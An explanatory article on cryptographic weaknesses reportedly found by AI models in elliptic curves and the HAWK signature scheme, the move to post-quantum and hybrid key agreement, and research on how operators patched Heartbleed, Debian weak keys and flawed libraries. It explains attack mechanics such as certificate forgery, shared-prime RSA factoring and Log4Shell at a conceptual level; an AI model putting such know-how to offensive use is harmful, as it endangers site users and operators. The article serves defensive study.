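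Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report of 7 December, in which people familiar with the matter described a serious mathematical attack on elliptic curves that needed no quantum computer. One of them said it seemed to affect only a weaker version. The newspaper could not establish how severe the weakness was. Bruce Schneier had also heard from a source he considered reliable that the elliptic curve P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. An attack that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ would count as a break, although nobody could carry it out.

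There is less reason to suspect RSA. Bellovin, on SMBlog, took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems had made no progress on factoring large numbers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had attended a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, but he may have meant only that both must eventually be replaced, which was already the plan.

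According to the New York Times, Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. Two groups also found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, and a third group may soon find this weakness. US officials worry most that China, with enough computing power, could find the same attack and decrypt data it has collected over about 15 years. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the attack for now.

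### Why one authority's key matters to every site

An intermediate certificate authority (CA) usually signs a bank's certificate, and a root CA signs the intermediate CA's certificate. The browser has the root CA's public key built in and checks each signature in turn until it reaches that key. Anyone can read these public keys. An attacker who could compute a CA's private key from its public key could issue a certificate with the bank's name and the attacker's own public key.

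The attacker doesn't need the bank's real key, so the attack works even if that key is a sound RSA key. It also works if the bank uses a different CA, because a browser will generally accept a certificate for any site from any CA it trusts. To use the false certificate, the attacker still has to get between the customer and the bank, for example by controlling the network the customer is on.

An attacker who has to repeat a long computation for each key will not bother with most people's keys, which is why ROCA put few ordinary Estonians at risk. But breaking one CA key would let an attacker impersonate any site. If breaking a P-256 key costs millions of dollars, the owners of small websites have little reason to worry about their own keys, but they do have reason to worry about the CAs'. That is why Google's decision to deal with CA keys first makes sense.

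*Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that about one in four unexpired certificates on the web comes from a CA with a P-256 key. That figure measures the repair work rather than the risk, since a forger could also target sites with the other three quarters. Nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline, and most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. The CAs have much more to do, some of it within two weeks of the announcement.

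Chrome will reject certificates from these CAs regardless of issue date, which is necessary because a forger can write any date on a certificate. The rule does not cover private CAs that a company has added to its own browsers. It also does not yet cover the key in a site's own certificate, though Google urges operators to replace P-256 keys there too. An attacker who broke such a key could impersonate only the sites that use it.

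### HAWK, a weakness found in time

HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature algorithm, had reached the third round of a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in the field.

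HAWK relies on the difficulty of working out how to turn one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, to match another. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make this easier, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible while the other made it work. Green noted that the model had used only known tools, but had applied them more thoroughly than anyone before.

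For HAWK-256, a small version of the algorithm, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which is 67 million times less. The attack is still impractical against the larger versions, but they would need keys twice as long to regain the security their designers had promised. Longer keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Anthropic informed the designers in June. No websites or devices needed changes because nobody had deployed HAWK yet.

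Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to new algorithms, and AI could test the candidates before everyone depended on them. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems at once. The December findings fit his view less well than HAWK does, because they concern algorithms that billions of people already use. But they came two years after NIST had finished the replacements, whereas in 2015, as Bellovin points out, there was no standardized and carefully examined alternative.

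### Changing algorithms without an outage

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in a running system without rebuilding it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls it the real measure of readiness, more than confidence in any one algorithm. Web connections have some agility because the browser and the server negotiate which algorithms to use, so an updated server can offer a new one while still serving older browsers. A smart card with its algorithms in read-only memory has very little agility.

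How urgently an algorithm needs replacing depends on what it does. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) distinguishes key agreement, which gives the two sides a shared secret to protect their traffic, from certificate signatures, which prove who the server is. An attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later, so replacing the key agreement doesn't protect traffic already recorded. A false certificate works only while browsers still accept the CA's key, so it does no damage if they stop accepting that key in time.

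For key agreement, Google recommends a hybrid with the unwieldy name X25519MLKEM768. The browser and the server agree on two secrets in the same exchange:

1. The browser picks a secret number a and the server picks b. They send each other aG and bG on Curve25519, and both can then compute abG.
2. The browser also sends a fresh ML-KEM public key. The server uses it to send back a random secret that only the browser can recover.
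3. Both sides join the two secrets end to end and put them through a hash-based function, which produces the keys for the session.

An attacker who breaks the curve learns the first secret but not the second, so still cannot predict the session keys. An attacker who learns only the second secret, because ML-KEM turns out to be weak or a library bug reveals it, cannot predict them either.

Suppose that each algorithm has a 5 percent chance of failing within ten years, and that the failures are independent. The hybrid fails only if both do, which has a probability of 0.25 percent. Now suppose that some CAs sign with one algorithm and some with the other, and that browsers accept both. An attacker needs only one of them to fail, which has a probability of 9.75 percent. Variety among CAs therefore increases the risk, unlike variety within a connection. Valsorda points out that certificates are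 secure only once browsers trust no vulnerable keys, so adding post-quantum signatures achieves little before then.

The older half of the recommended hybrid uses one of the curves Valsorda suspects. If he is right, only ML-KEM protects the connection against a state that has the attack, although the curve still protects it against everyone else. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but now permits this one. Valsorda thinks the agency is in a hurry and chose the most widely available solution. Hybrid key agreement doesn't help if the server is an impostor with a forged certificate, because the browser would then be agreeing on keys with the attacker.

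### The cost of hurrying

Post-quantum keys and signatures are large. Under NIST's standards, an ML-KEM-768 public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for Curve25519. The larger key matters little because each connection sends only one. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and a browser has to check several per connection. Google is therefore preparing Merkle Tree Certificates, in which a CA signs a large batch of certificates at once and each site supplies a short proof that its own is in the batch. Until these are ready, CAs have to fall back on P-384 or RSA, which a quantum computer would also break, so many CAs will have to change twice.

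| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Deadline in the NSA's post-quantum rules for national security systems |
| Early 2027 | First Merkle Tree Certificates |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting CA keys that use P-256 |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems |
| 2029 | Google completes its transition, under a target it set in March 2026 |

NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms but has not published it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a repeat of the Year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing. Hasty changes cost more and can take important systems down. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, also urged calm and called the move a strategic priority, not an emergency. Joyce's view seems right for most organisations, provided they soon switch on hybrid key agreement, which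 is the easiest step and the only one where delay cannot be made up for later.

The larger risk is that everyone moves to one new standard and the same thing happens again. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. One candidate in NIST's competition, SIKE, had survived for years before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. ML-KEM, which is used for key agreement, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures, both rely on lattices with extra structure that makes them efficient, so a serious advance against such lattices could weaken both functions at once. Bellovin thinks Anthropic's November papers may show that these lattices are weaker than unstructured ones.

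Valsorda concludes the opposite from the same papers. He argues that confidence in the standards should increase, because AI companies are evidently attacking lattices and the best they have found is a purely theoretical result. This is a reasonable argument for one common standard that everybody examines, but it holds only if people keep examining the standard and the results become public. NIST has also standardized a signature algorithm that uses hash functions instead of lattices, and has chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a reserve for ML-KEM. But the NSA's rules allow only the two lattice algorithms for general use.

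The examination may now slow down. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already stopped the AI companies' cryptography research and had proposed rules for resuming it, including security clearances and a first look at any findings. The New York Times described a milder request to confine the work to small teams in close contact with the agency. One US official told the newspaper that the NSA did not believe it could legally impose binding restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

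## Internet scans of exposure and repair

Nobody knows yet how quickly operators will abandon the algorithms now under suspicion, but researchers have measured how operators responded to Heartbleed, Debian's weak keys and an earlier flaw in OpenSSL. Most of the evidence comes from internet scans, in which a program contacts many public addresses and records how each server answers. After each flaw, some operators acted within days, the large ones most reliably, while other servers stayed vulnerable for months or years.

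### Testing a server without attacking it

Weak keys are the easiest flaw to look for, because a server gives its public key to everyone who connects. Heartbleed was harder to scan for, because reading a server's memory would have been an attack. Durumeric and colleagues instead sent a heartbeat request with no payload, no padding and a stated length of zero. Correct servers discard such a message because it lacks the required padding, while vulnerable servers reply with only random padding, which exposes no private data.

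The earlier OpenSSL hole, announced in July 2002, let an attacker take over a web server by sending a value too long for the space set aside for it. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, tested for it by sending a value one byte too long. A repaired server rejected the value. On an unrepaired one, the extra byte landed in a field that the program was about to overwrite, so the connection went ahead as usual. Alarm systems could not distinguish this harmless probe from a real attack. Two administrators complained, so Rescorla dropped their servers from the study.

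The Heartbleed scanner had a bug that recorded servers as safe, instead of unknown, when a test timed out. Durumeric and colleagues estimated the error rate from two full scans. In the scan of 1 May, the program also fetched each server's home page after the test, so a successful fetch proved that the test had finished. The fetch failed for 24 percent of servers, and 44 percent of those had appeared safe, so at most 0.24 × 0.44, or about 10.5 percent, of the results were wrong. For the scan of 24 April, they counted servers that appeared safe but were found vulnerable a week later. These were almost certainly errors, since hardly anyone removes a patch, and they gave an error rate of 6.5 percent. The published figures are therefore slightly too low, but comparisons between networks or dates should still hold because the errors were spread evenly across the internet's addresses.

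A more serious limitation is that the team didn't start scanning until two days after the announcement. By then, the 100 most popular websites had all installed the patch.

### How many sites were vulnerable to Heartbleed

Durumeric and colleagues therefore had to work out the initial number indirectly. They looked at the million most popular websites and considered only those that offered HTTPS, which encrypts web connections.

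The upper bound is based on support for heartbeats, which a patched server normally keeps. Two days after the announcement, 60 percent of the HTTPS sites supported heartbeats, and 91 percent of these ran web server software known to be affected, such as Apache or Nginx. If all of those had been vulnerable, the vulnerable share would have been 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55 percent. This figure may be slightly too low for an upper bound, because it leaves out sites that had already switched heartbeats off, as Google and Akamai were doing.

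The lower bound comes from a survey made before the announcement. OpenSSL introduced TLS 1.1 and 1.2 in the same version as the heartbeat code, so a site that used OpenSSL and supported either protocol was almost certainly vulnerable. In the survey, 32.6 percent of sites supported at least one of them, and 72.7 percent of those ran affected server software. One missing check therefore exposed at least about 24 percent of popular encrypted sites. Codenomicon, one of the flaw's discoverers, had guessed 66 percent from the market share of Apache and Nginx, which was too high because many of those servers ran older versions of OpenSSL.

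The best-known sites were not much safer at first. The team found from company statements, press reports and another researcher's scan that at least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable.

The first scan found that 11.5 percent of the popular HTTPS sites were still vulnerable, so operators had repaired at least about half of the affected sites within two days. About 6 percent of all public HTTPS servers, or 2 million machines, were still vulnerable. More than half of these were in ten networks that together had 8.6 percent of all HTTPS servers. Nine of these networks belonged to hosting or cloud companies. The tenth belonged to the internet provider Comcast, and the vulnerable machines there were customers' Fortinet firewalls.

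The team also identified 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, security cameras, storage drives, video-conferencing systems and a cash register for pizza shops. Many owners of these devices had probably never heard of OpenSSL. Nearly half of the relays in Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, were still vulnerable three days after the announcement.

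### Fast repair at large sites and a long tail elsewhere

Between 9 April and 4 June 2014, the vulnerable share of popular HTTPS sites fell from 11.5 to 3.1 percent, with most of the drop in the first two weeks and little change after that. Between 24 and 55 percent of these sites had been vulnerable before repairs began, so operators had repaired roughly nine in ten of the vulnerable sites by 4 June.

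They had been much slower in 2002. Rescorla followed 891 servers that used OpenSSL, and two weeks after the announcement more than two thirds were still vulnerable. The results fit the curve

V = 36e⁻⁰·¹¹ᵗ + 60

where V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. The first term shrinks by about a tenth each day as the prompt operators finish their repairs. The 60 doesn't shrink, because it stands for everyone who was not going to act on the announcement alone.

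Six weeks later someone released Slapper, a worm that used the hole to take over Linux servers and spread to others. A second wave of repairs followed. Rescorla expected it to level off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable, and inferred that operators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act on an announcement, those who wait for attacks, and those who do nothing. Waiting can be reasonable, since hurried patches are sometimes faulty. OpenSSL had to replace its first patch within ten days because the patch gave attackers a way to crash the server, and most operators who had installed it did not install the replacement.

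Servers at large hosting companies did much better in this study. Rescorla grouped the servers by their block of internet addresses, as a rough guide to who ran them.

| Servers from the sample in one address block | Number of servers | Still vulnerable after 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 673 | 71% |
| 5 to 15 | 46 | 50% |
| 15 to 30 | 69 | 33% |
| More than 30 (all at the company Verio) | 69 | 15% |

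A hosting company can repair thousands of servers with one decision, or leave them all vulnerable. The hosting company Alabanza had repaired none of its servers in the sample after 27 days, then repaired every one after the worm appeared. In 2014, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers dropped from 4.6 to 2.6 percent in one day, mainly because a few of the worst-affected hosting companies patched their machines. Sharing a host therefore makes the speed of repair vary more, although it seems to help on average.

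Among independently run servers, those with up-to-date software were the most likely to get the repair. Rescorla also found that almost nobody used the easiest remedy, a one-line change that turned off the outdated protocol containing the flaw. Software vendors had not explained in most of their notices that the flaw affected only this protocol.

Debian's weak keys took even longer to replace. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) connected about once a day for almost six months to each of over 50,000 web servers that people at a Californian university had visited. They found 751 servers with weak keys. Of the servers that had weak keys at the start of the study, 30 percent still had them at the end. The team started four days after the flaw was announced, but records from the certificate authority VeriSign suggested that they had missed few early repairs.

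Operators replaced the weak keys at a slow, fairly steady rate, without the usual early rush. One reason is that many owners waited until their certificate expired and they had to get a new one anyway. Even then, in 16 cases, a CA renewed a certificate for the same weak key. Yilek and colleagues note that delay may have been rational, because the risk from eavesdroppers grows gradually the longer a weak key is in use. Heninger reports that five years after the announcement, 31,111 SSH servers, or 0.34 percent of those with RSA keys, still had Debian's weak keys.

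Some servers also stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed for years, but many of them may not matter much. CERT.at's *Heartbleed* (2017) reports that almost three years after the flaw was announced, about 0.22 percent of the encrypted web and mail servers for Austrian domains were still vulnerable. Two web servers, one holding unused domains and the other showing only a notice that the domain was for sale, accounted for 1,289 of the 1,557 affected web domains. Part of the decline since 2014 came from domains and servers disappearing or moving, not from repairs. By contrast, Rescorla's unrepaired servers included some at universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers. Even an abandoned server can be used to attack other people if an attacker takes it over, as the Slapper worm did. Heartbleed is less dangerous in this respect because it only leaks data.

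### Replacing keys and certificates

Few of the operators who patched Heartbleed also replaced their keys and revoked the old certificates. Of every 1,000 popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, about 730 installed the patch within a month. About 101 got a new certificate, but 14 of them kept the old private key. Only about 19 of the 101 revoked the old certificate.

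These figures, from Durumeric and colleagues, exclude the most diligent operators, who had finished the repair before the first scan. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, avoided this problem with an external test for whether a server had once run a vulnerable version, even if its operator had since patched it. The test wrongly flagged only 1.9 percent of servers. They found somewhat more repair, but after three weeks operators still had not replaced 73 percent of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87 percent. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that people were revoking certificates by hand.

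Mass revocation also strained the system CAs use to publish lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download. When Cloudflare revoked all its customers' certificates, the list at its CA, GlobalSign, grew from 2 KB to 4.7 MB, and Cloudflare estimated the cost of distributing it at $400,000 a month. Many browsers never checked the lists, so much of this effort achieved little.

Operators patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian flaw but replaced certificates more slowly. Durumeric and colleagues suggest that replacement was slower because keys affected by the Debian flaw were certainly weak, while keys on servers vulnerable to Heartbleed might not have leaked.

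### What a stolen key reveals

Yilek and colleagues describe the two usual ways a server and its visitors agree on session keys. The choice of method determines whether a thief with the server's private key can read old traffic.

In the older method, the browser chooses a secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it. Both sides derive the session keys from this secret. An eavesdropper who records the connection and steals the server's private key years later can decrypt the secret and read everything.

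The other method works like the exchange of aG and bG in the previous section, with fresh secret numbers for every connection. The server uses its private key only to sign the value it sends, and both sides can discard their secret numbers afterwards. A thief who later gets the private key can't use it to decrypt the recording, a property called forward secrecy.

In May 2014, only 44 percent of the connections that Durumeric and colleagues could observe, mostly at universities and research centres, had forward secrecy. The share had been growing by a few percentage points a month but stayed almost level from April to August, so Heartbleed evidently did not lead operators to adopt forward secrecy. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, no longer allows the older key exchange method that lacks it.

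Forward secrecy does not protect the passwords and messages that Heartbleed could leak directly from memory. It also fails if either side's secret numbers are predictable. Yilek and colleagues showed that an attacker who had watched every connection to an affected Debian web server since the server started could work out the secret numbers it generated for each connection, even if its long-term key was sound.

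### An experiment with warning emails

Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, repairs had nearly stopped. Durumeric and colleagues tested whether notifying operators of vulnerable machines would help. They left out printers, cameras and similar devices, which made up 56 percent of the vulnerable machines, because the owners often had no patch to install. For the remaining machines, about 150,000, they looked up each network's address for abuse reports.

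The researchers randomly divided these contacts into two groups. Group A got an email on 28 April listing its vulnerable machines and linking to a repair guide. Group B got the same email on 7 May. Between those dates, the email was the only systematic difference between the groups.

| | Group A (emailed) | Group B (not yet emailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Started patching within a day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
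| Started patching within eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, 47 percent more contacts had started patching in Group A than in Group B. Group B caught up after receiving the email, and the share of contacts that had started patching levelled off at about 57 percent in both groups. Because the assignment was random, the early difference is strong evidence that the emails caused the extra repairs. But a contact counted as having started if it had patched a single machine on its list, so the effect on the number of vulnerable machines may have been smaller. The experiment also can't show how many Group B contacts would eventually have acted without an email.

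Only 59 of the 2,308 contacts in Group A sent a personal reply, and 54 of those replies were friendly. The seventeen operators who answered a short questionnaire had all known about Heartbleed and had already done some repairs. They usually explained that their own scans had missed the unrepaired machines or that a customer controlled them. Seventeen willing respondents are too few to generalize from, but their answers suggest that a list of overlooked machines is more useful than another general warning.

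### Keys that share a prime

Scans can also reveal flaws that nobody has announced. For *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues collected public keys from 12.8 million TLS servers and 10.2 million SSH servers and looked for RSA keys that shared a prime factor.

Splitting one RSA number into its two primes is very hard, but finding a prime that two such numbers share is easy. For example, to find the prime shared by 11,413 and 12,827, a computer first divides the larger by the smaller, which leaves a remainder of 1,414. It then divides 11,413 by 1,414, which leaves 101. Since 101 divides 1,414 exactly, 101 is the shared prime. Dividing each original number by 101 gives the other primes, 113 and 127. For real keys, this takes about 15 millionths of a second.

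The researchers had 11 million different RSA numbers. Checking all 60 trillion pairs would have taken 30 years, so they multiplied all the numbers together and compared each one with the product of all the others. This took less than two hours because they arranged the multiplications and divisions efficiently.

Researchers obtained the private keys of 64,000 TLS servers, or 0.5 percent of those scanned. Nearly all were routers, firewalls and other devices that generate their keys automatically when first switched on. By then a device has collected hardly any unpredictable data, so two devices of the same model can generate the same first prime. If a little new data arrives before they generate the second, their keys look different but share a factor. The researchers traced the problem to products from 54 manufacturers. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* reports that a second group did a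 similar study the same year and factored 12,934 RSA moduli.

Almost none of these keys protected popular websites. Princeton CITP's *New research* reports that a trusted certificate authority had signed a certificate for only one of the factorable TLS keys, and that certificate had expired. The keys instead endangered the people who managed the routers and firewalls.

Several manufacturers published warnings, and Linux's developers fixed a weakness in its random number generator that had contributed to the problem. But replacing devices takes years, and *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, a follow-up study by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, found that weak keys were still common. Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* compared random samples of 10 million RSA keys for each year. The number that shared a prime fell from over 20,000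 in 2015 to about 1,200 in 2021, and most of the affected devices were models already identified in earlier studies. SandboxAQ's *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* found no such keys among millions, apart from some of Debian's.

The newest surveys also find few weak keys, though they cover different systems:

- Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, collected 31.6 million keys that programmers use to log in to GitHub and similar sites. In January 2025, 139 came from weak random numbers and 149 had shared or small factors.
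- *DROIDCCT* (2026) tested 505 million RSA keys from Android devices and found 94 weak ones. Eight came from one Marvell chip and the rest from devices with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware.
- Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes keys with regular blocks of zeros, found in old certificates of Yahoo and Verizon and on some NetApp devices.

The keys with blocks of zeros show that a survey finds only the kinds of weakness it tests for. A search for shared primes can miss a key that is weak for another reason.

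### What scans miss

A scan from the public internet can't reach a printer or database behind a company's firewall, but an intruder already inside the network can. It also misses programs that make connections but don't accept them. Heartbleed, for example, affected phones running Android 4.1.1, and nobody knew how many were in use.

Bäumer and colleagues found a flaw that no internet scan would have detected. When PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote machines, used the elliptic curve P-521, the first nine bits of the secret number used to make each signature were always zero. Someone with about 58 of a user's signatures could work out the private key. The public keys looked normal and the signatures travel inside encrypted connections, so the researchers discovered the problem only by testing the program in a laboratory.

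A scan also cannot show whether anyone has used a flaw. To look for Heartbleed attacks, Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic recorded at two research networks and a decoy server. The first attack they found came less than 22 hours after the flaw was announced, and by the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. Two thirds of the attempts came from two public services that let people test servers for the flaw. On the research networks, seven attackers succeeded against 12 machines.

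Reports of losses are rarer still. In one case from the study, thieves took 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the exchange BTCJam, which refunded them. Losses from Heartbleed were probably larger than reported, but OpenSSL kept no record of heartbeat messages, so most operators could not tell whether anyone had read their server's memory.

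## Dependency studies of how a flaw travels between programs

An internet scan finds a flawed library only on machines that respond to requests from outside. To find the other copies, researchers study the public registries from which programmers download ready-made code: npm for JavaScript, Maven Central for Java and PyPI for Python. Each item in a registry, called a package, lists the other packages it needs. Researchers can follow these lists to work out which packages contain a flawed library, but not which ones ever run the flawed part. In one large study of Maven, about eighty times as many packages contained a flawed library as ran the flawed part.

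### How a library gets into a product

A programmer writes a project file that lists the project's direct dependencies and the acceptable versions of each. A tool called a package manager downloads a suitable version of each one, then does the same for that package's own dependencies, and continues until it has them all. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports that the average Python package lists 2.6 dependencies and brings in about 130 more indirectly, counting repeats. Many package managers also write a lock file, which records the exact version of each installed package so that later builds use the same versions.

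How a program includes a library determines how many copies someone has to repair. With dynamic linking, the program contains only a reference to the library, and the operating system loads the machine's shared copy when the program starts. One update to that copy repairs every program that uses it. With static linking, the build tool copies the library into the program, so each program's maker has to rebuild it and release a new version. Programmers also paste a library's source files into their own projects, and then the library doesn't appear in any dependency list.

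A machine can contain hidden copies of a flawed library even if its owner installs every update. The Python package scppin uses another package, igraph, which includes its own copy of libxml2, a library for reading XML files. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, traced igraph's copy to an old Red Hat package with a known flaw. Installing scppin on an up-to-date Debian machine also installs that copy, which Debian's updates do not replace. Only about 2 percent of the 100,000 most popular Python packages bundle libraries this way, but 28 percent of the packages on PyPI, the Python package repository, depend on those packages.

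A container image holds a program and its own copies of the libraries and system files it needs, and its maker normally repairs a library by building a new image. Developers also build packages inside containers, so an old container can put old libraries into a new package. Alexopoulos and colleagues give the example of a build image that uses CentOS 7, a version of Linux that stopped receiving security fixes in June 2024. Firmware, the software inside devices such as routers and cameras, is often harder to repair, because the owner usually has to wait for the manufacturer to issue a complete new version.

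Copied source code is the hardest kind of dependency to trace. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study that found 6,292 npm packages containing undeclared copies of other packages. Of these, 207 had known flaws that npm's checking tool could not detect. The paper also cites a study in which fixes took a median of 27 weeks to get from one variant of a copied file to another.

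### Why the delays add up

Suppose the maintainers of a compression library publish a fix on day 0. An image tool uses the library, a web framework uses the image tool, and an online shop uses the framework. Each requires an exact version of the package below it, so it can't get the fix until that package publishes a new release.

| Who adopts the fix | Days taken | Fix in place on |
|---|---|---|
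| Image tool | 20 | Day 20 |
| Web framework | 45 | Day 65 |
| Online shop | 30 | Day 95 |

The shop waited 95 days even though nobody took longer than 45. Now suppose the framework's maintainers have pinned the image tool to version 2.3 because version 2.4 broke something, and the fix is in version 2.5. While that pin remains, the shop's developers can install every new release of the framework and still have the flawed library.

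They can get around this by requesting the repaired version of the library themselves. In Maven, a version that the shop names directly takes precedence over one named further down the chain. But the developers have to know that their software uses the library, and the framework may not work with the new version.

Many npm packages avoid the problem by accepting a range of versions. If every package in the chain accepts any compatible newer version, the shop gets the fix the next time its developers build the site, without waiting for anyone in between. A lock file blocks the fix until someone regenerates the file. Ranges also let new mistakes or malicious code arrive as quickly as fixes.

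*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured these delays in Maven for 2,676 flaws and about 132,000 projects. Level 0 is the flawed package, level 1 contains the packages that use it directly, and so on.

| Level | Mean days from publication of the flaw to repair | Median days | Median days from last vulnerable release to next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 65 | 62 |
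| 1 | 429 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 597 | 334 | 40 |
| 3 | 792 | 355 | 41 |

Each further level added about six months to the mean. The times in the last column are much shorter, probably because maintainers kept publishing releases with the old dependency before they published one without it. Przymus and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they considered only the last vulnerable version of each package and the next release.

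### Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events such as failed logins. Vulnerable versions looked for instructions in the text they recorded, and one kind made the library fetch an object from another machine. An attacker could put such an instruction in a username, for example, and a program that logged the name might download and run the attacker's code. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December 2021.

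Google (2021) surveyed every version of every package in Maven Central. By 16 December it had found 35,863 packages, more than 8 percent of the registry, with at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code. It later cut the figure to just over 17,000, or about 4 percent, because only one of the two Log4j components it had counted contained the flaw. Even the lower figure was far above the median for flaws in Maven, which was less than 0.1 percent of packages.

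In the first count, only about 7,000 packages depended on Log4j directly. In more than 80 percent of affected packages, the library was more than one level down the dependency chain, often five levels and sometimes nine. Within a week, maintainers had published fixed versions of 4,620 packages, or 13 percent of those affected. Google considered this a rapid response but expected a full repair to take years, because fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever been fixed. The survey left out Java programs that their makers distribute directly, including many finished products.

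### How far the most-used packages reach

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, mapped the npm registry as of April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and 4.5 million direct dependencies. They defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The top five packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20 to 25 percent of the registry. Up to 40 percent of all packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw.

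The newest large npm study, *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), found a lower share. Robinson and colleagues took a random sample of about a quarter of the registry and looked up the dependencies of each package's current version. Of 1,077,946 packages, 21.6 percent had a known flaw among their dependencies. The lower share doesn't show that npm has become safer, because Zimmermann and colleagues followed dependencies between package names, whereas Robinson and colleagues checked specific versions.

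The shares are higher in Maven. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4.1 million releases and found that 1 percent had a known flaw of their own, while another 46.8 percent had one only through their dependencies. It counted every release, so packages with many releases carry more weight. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues, 2025) looked only at the latest releases and found that flaws in transitive dependencies affected 62.9 percent of them, so old releases that nobody uses any more cannot explain the high figures.

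A few flaws cause most of this exposure. Robinson and colleagues found 2.15 million cases of a package depending on a flawed version, and 23 of the 1,515 flaws accounted for half of those cases. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 flaws in Maven. The median flaw reached nine projects, and the most widespread reached 4,386. The top 10 percent of flaws accounted for 72 percent of the exposure.

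This concentration is a reason to guard the most-used libraries well, because a small number of reviewers could protect a large part of the registry. Fixing a few libraries would still leave most affected packages with other flaws. Removing the five most common npm flaws would eliminate 21 percent of the cases but completely clear only 8.5 percent of the affected packages.

### Fixes that nobody installs

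In npm, half of the flaws had existed for almost five years before a fix appeared. But Robinson and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 83 percent of the flaws before publication, and Hasan and colleagues found almost the same share in Maven. For the other Maven flaws, projects waited between a few days and more than four months after publication for a fix.

Most projects missed the chance to adopt a fix before the flaw became public. Hasan and colleagues could date 1,677 adoptions, and 85 percent of these came after disclosure, by a median of 88 days. The researchers also read 171 of the update requests and related discussions. Only 12 mentioned the flaw, so most projects seem to have received the fix through routine maintenance rather than because they had heard about the flaw.

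Automatic updates may therefore help more than more prominent warnings. Dependabot, a tool on the code-hosting site GitHub, can propose an update whenever a new version of a dependency comes out. Projects with this feature switched on adopted fixes a median of 10.4 days after release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Some of the difference may arise because more careful teams switch it on, and the feature was in use for only 8.5 percent of the adoptions. The cases with known dates make up less than 4 percent of all pairs of a flaw and a project exposed to it, and they exclude projects that never installed the fix.

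### How many programs can reach the flawed code

A library may have hundreds of functions, and a program that uses three of them may never run the flawed one. Critics of the dependency counts therefore use reachability analysis. They build a call graph, a map of which function calls which, and look for a path from the program to the flawed function.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) examined 3 million Maven releases in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*. About 40 percent had a known flaw among their dependencies, but only 1.2 percent of those, or fewer than 1 in 200 of all the releases, had a path to the flawed code. Counting only the releases with such a path also changed the ranking of the flaws, including three of the most widespread.

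| Package with the flaw | Releases that depend on it | Releases with a path to the flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| jackson-databind | 233,430 | 1,153 |
| netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 |
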